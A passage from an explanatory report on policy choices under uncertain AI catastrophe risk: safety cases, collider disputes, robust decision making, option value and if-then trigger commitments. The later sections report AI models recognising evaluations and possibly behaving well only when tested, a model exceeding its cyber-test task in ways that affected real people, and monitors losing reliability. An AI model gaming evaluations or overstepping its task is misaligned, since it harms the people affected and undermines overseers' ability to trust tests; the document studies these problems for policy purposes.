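The weakest part of the calculation is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. A mistake in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous. If the reader also put the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument at one in a billion, the report's figure would hardly change. Ord and colleagues admit that this number is the hardest to estimate, and use it mainly to show what someone would have to believe to accept the risk.

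Applying the formula to a forecast like the sceptics' 0.1% could count the forecaster's doubts about her own reasoning twice, because her credence should already include them. The formula is better suited to a developer's written case for safety. Suppose the case puts the risk at one in a million but has a 5% chance of being flawed, and the government would use the concerned experts' 25% if it were. The overall risk is then about 1.25%, which is more than 12,000 times the developer's figure but still below the 2% threshold, so a good safety case can change the decision even if nobody should believe its exact figure.

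### The collider dispute

The best-documented dispute of this kind concerned particle colliders, which smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened on Long Island in 2000, some people feared it could create "strangelets", clumps of exotic matter that might convert the whole Earth into more of the same. An influential analysis estimated how many strangelets cosmic ray collisions in space would produce. Newly forming stars would absorb these strangelets, so the analysis could use the rate of supernovae, or exploding stars, to put the chance of disaster below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, far larger than the risk it had calculated.

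The argument from the Earth's survival turned out to have a gap. In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people can observe only a universe in which their own planet has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected argument put the risk below one in a trillion per year, but by then the collider had been running for five years, justified by the flawed argument.

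Fears about its successor, the Large Hadron Collider at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, centred on black holes. Physicists had expected any that formed to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, but two of them had proposed using colliders to test whether Hawking radiation occurs. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano then gave a safety argument with three layers. Black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they were both stable and neutral, the survival of dense stars showed that they could not grow fast enough to be dangerous. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because if one layer is wrong, the next still gives a reason to think the collider is safe.

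"Probing the Improbable" argued that the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider did not settle whether it was safe to run. A disaster would have killed 6.5 billion people, so a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would allow a probability of at most 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and the paper found no good argument for a figure that low. The collider has since run for years without a disaster, but that is little help in judging whether the original risk was one in a million or one in a trillion.

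Opponents of the collider also went to court. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, reports that no judge ruled on whether the collider was safe. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed one case, *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, for lack of jurisdiction, and CERN has legal immunity in its host countries. Johnson, a law professor, thinks that even a court with jurisdiction would have struggled. Judges normally weigh the harm to each side before halting an activity, but the end of the world would outweigh any other harm. Judges also rely on expert witnesses, and in Johnson's view every physicist had a personal stake in the outcome, because of either their career or a fear that the collider would kill them.

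A judge also could not safely rely on a tiny probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰. That is small enough to ignore if it is right, but the chance that the figure is wrong must be far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

Johnson's solution is for judges to examine how reliable the safety argument is without trying to settle the physics. They would look for four kinds of weakness:

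- defects in the underlying theory;
- mistakes in the scientific work;
- credulity or neglect among the people responsible;
- bias or outside influence.

Judges can investigate much of this with ordinary legal skills. They can see, without understanding Hawking radiation, that physicists were relying on it while some of those physicists wanted the collider to test it. Johnson expected similar cases about other technologies, including artificially intelligent machines. In a case about an AI system, a judge could ask whether the people who declared it safe would profit from its release, whether outsiders had checked their work, and what had happened to employees who disagreed.

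These questions would help a court decide how far to trust the developer, but not how likely a catastrophe would be if the developer were wrong. A company with a strong financial interest may still have built a safe system. A judge who found serious weaknesses in the developer's argument could order an independent review before release to address them, without having to choose between estimates of 0.1% and 25%.

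## Testing policies across many possible futures

So far the government in the worked example has had to choose between proceeding and delaying, but real governments usually have options in between. Suppose the developer could first give its system to a few thousand approved users, watch what happens, and then admit the public in steps. This staged release costs 2 units of postponed benefits and removes 20% of the danger. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe when the government simply proceeds, the expected losses are:

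- 1,000*p* for proceeding;
- 2 + 800*p* for staged release;
- 10 + 500*p* for delay.

Proceeding has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below 1%, staged release when it is between 1% and about 2.7%, and delay when it is higher. The geometric mean of the experts' odds corresponds to a probability of 1.8%. Staged release now has the lowest expected loss at that probability, at 16.4 units compared with 17.9 for proceeding and 19.0 for delay.

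Neither group of experts would choose staged release based on its own estimates. The sceptics would accept it fairly readily, since they think it is only 1.8 units worse than proceeding. The concerned experts think it is 48 units better than proceeding but 67 units worse than delay. All these figures assume that delay halves the danger, which nobody has shown.

### How robust decision making works

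In robust decision making, the method Lempert and colleagues proposed for long-term policy, analysts start with the options and look for the conditions under which each would fail. The method grew out of arguments at RAND in the early 1980s about computer models of war. When a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands in 1982, everyone knew which forces would fight, and critics of the models challenged advocates to predict the result. The advocates declined because they thought the models were useful for insight rather than prediction. Given this limitation, robust decision making uses models to look for weaknesses in a plan.

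RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* presents the method as a cycle of four steps:

1. The people involved in the decision list the policies they could adopt, the uncertainties, the models that link policies to results, and the measures of success.
2. A computer runs each policy through many futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. Analysts look for a simple description of the futures in which a policy fails.
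4. Decision-makers compare the policies, and either choose one or return to the beginning with a revised policy that deals with the failures.

The revision matters because the best policy may not be on the original list. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of flood defences, where a first round of tests might suggest an arrangement of walls that nobody had considered.

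*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) uses as its main example an early study by David Robalino and Robert Lempert. The study compared ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions, including a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and both together. Its model simulated people and firms choosing energy technologies, and had 30 uncertain inputs. A computer search picked out 1,611 varied futures that fitted economic theory and past data. Their projected emissions for the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten.

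The tax alone did best when climate damage was small and new technologies spread easily, but even then the combination was not far behind. In all other futures, the combination did better. A politician could therefore support the combination without knowing how bad climate change would be. The researchers also used a computer to search for futures that contradicted their conclusion and found none. However, every future came from the same model, so the search could not reveal a mistake in the model. No model of AI development is based on even this much data, so a similar study of AI would depend on much rougher assumptions.

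### When delay fails

The worked example is simple enough to test by hand. Let delay cost *C* units and remove a share *r* of the danger, while staged release still costs 2 units and removes 20%. Delay is then better than proceeding when *p* is above its action threshold, *C*/(1,000*r*). If *r* is above 20%, delay is better than staged release when

p > (C − 2)/(1,000 × (r − 0.2))

Delay is the best option only if the chance of catastrophe is above both limits. The table shows the higher of the two.

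| Share of the danger that delay removes | Delay costs 5 units | Delay costs 10 units | Delay costs 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | Never best | Never best | Never best |
| 25% | 6% | 16% | 96% |
| 50% | 1% | 2.7% | 16% |
| 80% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 8% |

The concerned experts would stop recommending a 10-unit delay if they came to think it removed less than about 23% of the danger. They could come to think this without changing their minds about AI, for example by noticing that a rival company would use the time to catch up.

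A mistake about what delay achieves can also add a lot to expected losses. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% and delay does nothing to reduce it, a government that delays has an expected loss 58 units higher than under a staged release. If delay instead raises the danger by a fifth, the difference is 108 units. By comparison, a government that is right that delay halves the danger, but delays when the danger is only 0.1%, has an expected loss 9.5 units higher than necessary.

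Surveys have asked experts about the danger far more often than about how much particular measures would reduce it. The Delphi study is a partial exception. Its experts' estimates imply that "pragmatic" safeguards would remove about 44% of the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities. That is close to the 50% used in the worked example, but nobody has checked it against experience.

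A fuller test combines four chances of catastrophe (0.1%, 1.8%, 12.6% and 25%), three costs of delay (5, 10 and 50 units) and five effects of delay on the danger. Delay can raise the danger by 20%, leave it unchanged, or reduce it by 20%, 50% or 80%. This gives 60 futures. An option fails in a future if its expected loss is more than 20 units above that of the best option.

Delay fails in 24 of the 60 futures. In 16 of these, delay costs 50 units, and either the danger is small or delay removes at most 20% of it. In the other eight, delay costs less, but the danger is at least 12.6% and delay leaves it unchanged or increases it.

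Suppose the government addresses this second kind of failure by negotiating a joint delay with its rivals and inspecting their laboratories. This adds 5 units to the cost but ensures that the delay removes at least 20% of the danger. The joint delay fails only when its total cost is 55 units.

| Option | Failures in 60 futures | When it fails | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 30 | The danger is 12.6% or more | 195 |
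| Delay | 24 | Delay is expensive or doesn't reduce a large danger | 148 |
| Joint delay | 16 | Delay is expensive and either the danger is small or delay removes only 20% of it | 55 |
| Staged release | 11 | The danger is 12.6% or more and delay would remove at least half of it, except in one case where delay is too expensive | 147 |

The test favors staged release by assuming that it removes 20% of the danger in every future. It might remove less, because a dangerous system might behave well with a few thousand users, or a thief might copy it at the first stage. With the original figures for delay, staged release is never the best option unless it removes more than 10% of the danger. The joint delay depends on an equally favorable assumption, that inspectors can tell whether a rival has stopped.

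### Good enough in how many futures?

Staged release fails least often, but its worst failure is much worse than the joint delay's. A government that wants the smallest maximum regret would choose the joint delay, while one that wants an acceptable result as often as possible would choose staged release.

The second aim is called robust satisficing. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose it in *What Makes A Good Decision?* as a standard of rational choice when nobody knows the probabilities well. The decision-maker first decides what result would be good enough, then picks the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

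Mogensen and Thorstad think robust satisficing is attractive because people reasonably fear that the best policy on their best guess might be disastrous on other probabilities that the evidence allows. Worst-case rules also guard against this, but they consider only the most extreme probabilities, while robust satisficing considers the whole range. In the worked example, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule uses only the concerned experts' 25%, so it gives no weight to the advantage of staged release at more moderate probabilities.

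To do so, however, it has to count futures, and the count depends on which futures the analyst lists. If the government leaves out the two lower probabilities, 30 futures remain. Staged release still fails in 11 of them, but the joint delay now fails in only six and becomes the more robust option. Counting each future once has the same effect as treating all of them as equally likely, so a method meant for people who reject probabilities seems to use them implicitly.

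Mogensen and Thorstad take this objection seriously. They consider a reply that works for a set of probabilities, such as the range from 0.1% to 25%. If the evidence doesn't support any one probability as correct, the number of members of the set that favour a policy measures only the policy's support, not how likely it is to be right. But the reply doesn't work for futures, since exactly one of them will happen. It also fits badly with how researchers in this field talk about "unknown" probabilities, as if there were a correct figure to find.

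They are more positive about looking for acceptable results instead of the best ones. They compare the futures or probabilities in the set to voters. Counting how often an option comes first resembles an ordinary election, in which similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax combined with subsidies and 40% prefer the tax alone. If two slightly different combinations are on the ballot, each may get 30%, and the tax alone wins. Robust satisficing avoids this problem in the same way as approval voting, which lets people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so that both combinations would probably beat the tax alone.

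That advantage depends on how the government defines "acceptable". Mogensen and Thorstad advise against using regret, although the method's developers often use it, as does the 60-future test. Under regret, adding a new proposal can make a previously acceptable option fail. A fixed limit on the loss would avoid this, but every option might exceed that limit in the most dangerous futures.

Mogensen and Thorstad point out that there is almost no evidence that robust decision making works for long-range decisions. Researchers have studied how people use and respond to the tools, but the policies' long-term effects have not yet occurred. Past failures of ordinary forecasting don't show that this alternative is better. For now, it is safest to use robust decision making to discover how policies fail, and to treat the final count with suspicion.

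### Searching near a first guess

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, is another way to look for robust policies. The analyst starts with a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result, then asks how wrong the estimate could be before each option falls short of that minimum. The analyst prefers the option that tolerates the largest error.

Suppose the government's best estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 1.8%, and it wants an expected loss below 20 units. With the original figures, proceeding and delay both meet this standard until the chance reaches 2%, while staged release meets it until 2.25%. Under info-gap theory, the government should therefore choose staged release.

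The calculation does not cover what would happen at 25%, where delay would be 67 units better. The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich, the best-known critic of info-gap theory, objects that it is the wrong way to deal with severe uncertainty. If the first guess may be badly wrong, a search that spreads outwards from it and stops at the first failure may never reach the true value. He argues that the theory is a worst-case rule applied only near the guess.

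Ben-Haim replies that a worst-case analysis over every possibility would often be useless, because there may be no limit to how bad things could get. His defenders add that even a poor estimate may be the best available, so it is useful to know how much error a plan can tolerate. That is a fair defence for an engineer whose measurements of a cracked beam are slightly off, but it is much weaker for AI, where experts' estimates differ by a factor of 250 and the first guess largely determines the answer. Robust decision making at least searches the whole range its users specify, though it too can miss a possibility that nobody thought to include.

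### What researchers have tried for AI

Only one of the three main attempts to apply these ideas to AI has produced results, and they are preliminary. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different emergencies, without first ranking the emergencies by likelihood. They cite the British government's national risk register, which had pandemic influenza at the top from 2008 to 2020. The government's preparations did not allow for the spread of disease by people without symptoms, which happened with Covid-19.

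The researchers collected scenarios about loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid picking only familiar stories, they chose three yes-or-no features for each type, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios covering every combination. They then listed 65 capabilities, such as containing a model that is already in use. For each capability in each scenario, a rater judges whether it would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. The rater also scores how much it would help and what harm it might do to others.

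In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules for setting priorities. The main exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the outcome decisively. Mobilising institutions did so in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed system. All but one of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, with no substitutes, so a government with 11 of those 12 might be little better off than one with none.

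Mengesha and colleagues describe these results as illustrative because the researchers did the rating themselves and most of the capabilities remain unrated. They also recognise that counting futures can mislead when the set of scenarios is unbalanced. When US officials used 15 planning scenarios to decide what emergency services needed, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities. Spreading scenarios evenly across chosen features makes such a bias easier to see, although someone still has to choose the features.

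The other two attempts are designs. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing people who write disaster scenarios with insurance underwriters, who price risks. An agency would write a detailed account of a possible AI catastrophe, and the underwriters would estimate its probability and cost. The agency would then publish a revised estimate of the overall risk and write another scenario. The writers and underwriters would work independently, so that the people who invent a disaster do not also decide how likely it is.

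The paper supports the design with a mathematical model. In its simplest form, total losses up to time *t* are

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where *N(t)* is the number of disasters by then and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. An analyst who relies only on history leaves out every kind of disaster that has not yet happened. Each new scenario adds one to the list, so the estimate becomes more complete. But the model assumes that the scenario contains all the information underwriters need to value it. For an AI catastrophe, experts with plenty of information still disagree about the probability, and underwriters may do no better.

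Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose that the US government require insurers to take part in such an exercise, modelled on an existing one for terrorism. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers above a certain size must estimate what it would cost. The 2026 scenario combines a cargo plane exploding over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. At least 90% of these insurers respond, and the whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. An AI version would therefore be cheap to try, but so far it is only a proposal.

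The terrorism exercise mainly collects figures for losses, not probabilities. A similar exercise for AI would help the government check the 1,000 units in the worked example, but would not settle whether the risk is 0.1% or 25%. The essay acknowledges that AI disasters could be global and could trigger one another, but argues that their damage would often resemble damage from events insurers already know how to assess, whatever role AI played. This is plausible for a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals and banks, but insurers have no comparable experience of people losing control of an AI system.

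The proposal is appealing partly because underwriters make careful estimates when their companies' money is at stake. But Anthropic itself has warned that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Insurers could still estimate a loss they would refuse to insure, but they would have less reason to get it right.

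### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor think the probability estimates are too unreliable to justify restrictions. They would rather make society resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could, for example, protect power grids and hospitals from cyberattack and improve the reporting of accidents. The argument is essentially that better defences are robust, because they are useful whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or an AI system out of control, and even if AI progress stalls. Restricting who may build advanced AI has drawbacks even if the danger is imaginary. It can also leave society dependent on a few companies' systems, so that one failure affects everybody.

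The argument for resilience is strong for disasters that people survive. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert thought a disaster of this smaller kind more likely than not by 2050, so a government does not need to expect extinction to want better defences. But resilience depends on surviving the first failure. A society can't learn from an accident that kills everyone, or recover if an AI system has permanently taken control of the institutions that would organise the recovery.

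Suppose a resilience programme costs 3 units and halves the loss from a survivable catastrophe, but does nothing about an unsurvivable one. For simplicity, assume that either kind of catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000 units without the programme. If 80% of the risk comes from survivable catastrophes, the programme is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe is above 0.75%. At 1.8%, the expected loss with the programme is 13.8 units, compared with 16.4 for staged release. If only 10% of the risk comes from survivable catastrophes, the programme is worthwhile only when the chance of catastrophe is above 6%. At the concerned experts' 25%, the expected loss with the programme is about 240 units, compared with 135 for delay.

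Supporters of resilience can reply that smaller failures would probably come first and give society time to adapt. This reply depends on whether an advanced system would fail visibly while people could still correct it, which experts dispute. Mengesha and colleagues' pilot also suggests that resilience may be harder to build than it sounds, because a government might need nearly all the relevant capabilities before an emergency began.

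A government can also do some of both through a staged release. Banks, hospitals and power companies could use the system to find and repair weaknesses in their defences before the public, including criminals, had access to it.

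## Acting now, waiting, or committing to triggers

A staged release limits the harm a dangerous system can do and gives the government evidence about the system before everyone can use it. The calculations so far left out the value of that evidence. They assumed that the government decides once, with what it knows today, but it could hold the system back for a while, look for better evidence and then decide.

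### Keeping a choice open

Economists call this benefit "option value", the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Suppose a government is deciding whether to flood a valley for a dam, and its best estimate is that the dam is worth slightly more than the valley. If it waits, it can still build next year, but if it builds now, it can't act on later evidence that the valley was worth more. Comparing only the average values of the dam and the valley ignores this difference and so leads to building too often.

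The argument works only if one choice is harder to undo than the other and the government expects to learn something that could change its mind. The government doesn't also have to dislike risk.

### What a test is worth

In the worked example, suppose the government gives the concerned experts a weight of 10% and the sceptics 90%. Delay then has an expected loss of 22.95 units and proceeding 25.9, so the government would delay. If it could find out which group was right before choosing, it would proceed when the sceptics were right and delay when the concerned experts were right, and its expected loss would be

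0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 135 = 14.4

The knowledge is therefore worth 22.95 − 14.4 = 8.55 units. All of this value comes from avoiding a needless delay, because the government would have delayed if it had learned nothing. So a developer who thinks the danger is imaginary has good reason to want the research done.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a safety test gives an alarm 80% of the time if the concerned experts are right and 10% of the time if the sceptics are. After an alarm, the government delays. After a clean result, the weight on the concerned experts falls from 10% to 2.4%, which is below the 7.6% at which the advice changes, so the government proceeds. Delaying when the sceptics are right wastes 9.5 units, and proceeding when the concerned experts are right adds 115, so the test is worth

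(0.9 × 0.9 × 9.5) − (0.1 × 0.2 × 115) ≈ 5.4

The first part is the needless delay that the test avoids, and the second is the danger that it misses. The value falls quickly as the test gets worse, even if false alarms stay at 10%:

| Share of real dangers the test catches | Weight on the concerned experts after a clean result | Choice after a clean result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Proceed | 7.7 |
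| 80% | 2.4% | Proceed | 5.4 |
| 50% | 5.8% | Proceed | 1.9 |
| 30% | 8.0% | Delay | 0 |

If the test catches only 30% of real dangers, a clean result is too weak to change the decision, so the government would delay whatever the test found. The test has to catch about a third of real dangers to be useful.

The government could also release the system first, test it afterwards, and recall it if the test raises an alarm. Suppose that holding the system back during the test loses 2 units, and that a successful recall is as good as having delayed. Then releasing first is better only if a recall would succeed at least 76% of the time. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded or stolen its weights (the numbers that make it work).

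### Restrictions can be hard to undo too

Arrow and Fisher's argument favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, which is not always delay. A new regulator can be hard to abolish once it has staff, powers and allies among the companies it protects from competition. A country that loses its lead in AI may not regain it, and people who die during a delay cannot benefit from later cures. Climate economists have long faced a similar problem, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and governments can't recover money spent on avoiding emissions.

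In the example with a 10% weight on the concerned experts, delay is better by only 2.95 units. A 6% chance that a temporary delay would become a lasting restriction, with a further loss of 50 units, would make delay the worse choice. It therefore matters how easily the delay can be undone. A rule that expires after six months unless lawmakers renew it is easier to undo than a permanent agency, and both are probably easier to undo than the release of a powerful model's weights.

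### Tests that models can recognise

How useful it is to wait depends on whether tests can detect the danger, and some tests were becoming less reliable in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes good behaviour harder to interpret, but it does not mean the test failed, because a model can consider this possibility and still behave as it would anywhere else.

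A test that would otherwise catch 80% of real dangers would catch only 32% if a dangerous model recognised the test 60% of the time and behaved well whenever it did. The test would then no longer be worth running. A government that didn't notice the decline could end up worse off than with no test. If it still believed the test caught 80% of dangers when the true figure was 10%, it would proceed after clean results that meant nothing, and its expected loss would rise from 22.95 to 25.6 units.

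A dispute over tests of Mythos 5 and newer models shows how hard it is to tell why a model behaves well in an evaluation. UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with real internet access enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the evaluation. The improvement is reassuring if it came from training, but if the models recognised the evaluation, it is weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

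Test awareness is only one of the difficulties. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

Outside reviewers reached a similar conclusion about one company's own evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report rating the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for the testing organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with it as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. In the terms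 of the worked example, they accepted the clean result but doubted the catch rate. This doubt matters more for the next model than for the current one, because limited ability will not remain a reason for reassurance as models improve.

### Learning too early or too late

Some of the best evidence about a technology comes only from using it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident. That evidence could not have existed when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model.

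David Collingridge described the general problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma of control, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge noted that an early British commission on the motor car thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Scientific panels call a related problem with AI the evidence dilemma.

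Dependence on AI is already growing. Scribner (2026) observes in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* that AI agents become more valuable when people give them access to email, messages and the internet, although each permission adds risk. A company that has rebuilt its work around such agents will resist a later order to disconnect them.

Collingridge recommended making choices that are easy to correct, so that mistakes do less harm, rather than waiting until people can foresee everything. For example, a hospital could keep staff who can work without its AI system, even if this makes the system look like a poorer investment.

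In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to be dangerous. Some sectors that adopt it cannot go back. Society becomes more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster, so the best policy in the model is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can justify slower adoption, because there is more to lose. Companies adopt too quickly when they do not bear all the damage themselves.

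The model supports using AI to plan school timetables before using it to run a power grid. It is less helpful for judging extinction risk, because a period without trouble is reassuring only if a dangerous technology would probably have caused some by then. AI developers also replace their systems every few months, so years without a disaster are little evidence that the newest one is safe. A system that behaved well only until it was powerful enough to do otherwise would also have a reassuring record up to that point.

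A pause can also come too early to be useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. He suggests that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that an extra year or two of research with today's models could greatly reduce the danger. This is plausible, since researchers can only study deception in models that deceive, but a government could have spent 2023 training inspectors and writing laws, which does not depend on the model.

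### Deciding in advance what to do

Even if nobody knows when good evidence will arrive, a government can decide in advance how to respond to it. A trigger commitment is a promise to take a stated measure in response to a stated observation. Holden Karnofsky argues for such commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In one of his examples, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that users could not easily get this help, and would delay the model if the safeguards weren't ready.

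Such a promise is attractive because people can agree on it while disagreeing about whether anyone will ever have to keep it. Suppose both groups in the worked example consider a promise to delay if the 80% test gives an alarm and to proceed otherwise, and that the test itself costs nothing. The sceptics expect any alarm to be false, so they think the promise is less than 1 unit worse than proceeding. The concerned experts expect it to avoid 92 of the 115 units that an outright delay would avoid. Both groups prefer it to staged release, which the sceptics considered 1.8 units worse than proceeding and the concerned experts expected to avoid 48 units.

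Experts may then disagree about how reliable the test is instead. Concerned experts who believed it caught 30% of real dangers would expect the promise to avoid only 34.5 units. But the test's reliability is easier to study than the chance of extinction. For instance, evaluators can train a model to misbehave in a known way and see how often the test detects it.

Flood planners have worked out the practical side in more detail. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues describe a plan as a map of possible routes. Planners identify the conditions under which each measure would stop working, choose signs to watch, and prepare the next measure in time. London's flood plan for the Thames Estuary works this way. Engineers track the sea level, and the government has to decide on a new barrier long before the existing one becomes inadequate, because planning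 and building it would take decades.

A usable commitment therefore has to specify the observation that triggers it, the measure, the lead time and who decides. UK AISI provides a small example of a pause with stated conditions for ending it. After the incident with Mythos 5, it stopped its riskiest cyber tests and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designed the tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and could resume most testing. The institute set these conditions only after the incident. A company would find such a pause harder because, unlike the institute, it has competitors waiting to take its place.

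### Allowing enough time

Lead time matters more for AI than for the Thames because the danger may grow much faster than the sea rises. If a dangerous ability doubles at regular intervals, the trigger has to be set at

dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the ability doubles every four months and the protective measure takes a year to put in place. The trigger must then be set at one-eighth of the dangerous level, or at about one twenty-seventh if observers also notice the ability seven months late. The growth rate is illustrative, but a seven-month delay is realistic. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an incident from January that Anthropic discovered only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems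 during tests, but the search left out some transcripts that belonged in it.

Governments can be slower still. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, whose kind take a whole day to greet one another. Amodei adds that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now write most of the leading AI companies' software. A government that needs two years to pass a law would have to start long before the evidence satisfied its sceptical advisers. It could shorten the lead time by passing the law early and having it take effect only when the trigger is met.

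An early trigger will also go off for many harmless models. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false alarms make a threshold less credible and create pressure to relax it. Matching the response to the strength of the evidence can reduce this problem. An early sign would lead only to closer inspection, and a developer would have to stop only after a stronger sign.

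### How triggers fail

Developers and evaluators may not agree on whether a trigger has been met. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for models that can automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Part of the difficulty is measurement. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, points out that the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that the scores no longer show improvement. Saturated tests can't be used to tell whether models nearing a threshold have crossed it.

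Outsiders often cannot check the answer either. For a second study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access and could publish its main conclusions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The conclusions may still be right, but the public has to take them on trust, as does a rival that has promised to stop if Anthropic stops.

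Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Changing a threshold is sensible when research shows that the old one measured the wrong thing, but a company under pressure can find other reasons to change it. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of going further and dropping its promise to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

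Keeping the choice of whether to stop has option value for the company, but a trigger commitment is useful to everyone else because it removes that choice. A promise that the company can revise when keeping it becomes expensive offers little protection, because it was made for those occasions. A reasonable compromise would be to let companies change a threshold only with an outside body's approval, and only for models they have not yet begun to train.

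Competition makes even a sincere promise harder to keep. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous threshold without them. This is understandable, because one company's restraint may achieve little once a rival has the same ability. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful one can release all the others from their commitments. Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to contribute enough money together to avoid a disaster. Contributions collapsed when players did not know where the threshold for disaster lay, even among those who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes.

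Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies and agencies would file their if-then plans before a crisis. They could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers. A bond works only if losing it would cost more than keeping the promise. In the worked example, a company worth 20 units would lose 5 from a delay, so it would need a bond of about 5 units, a quarter of its value. Few companies would post a bond that large unless a law required it.

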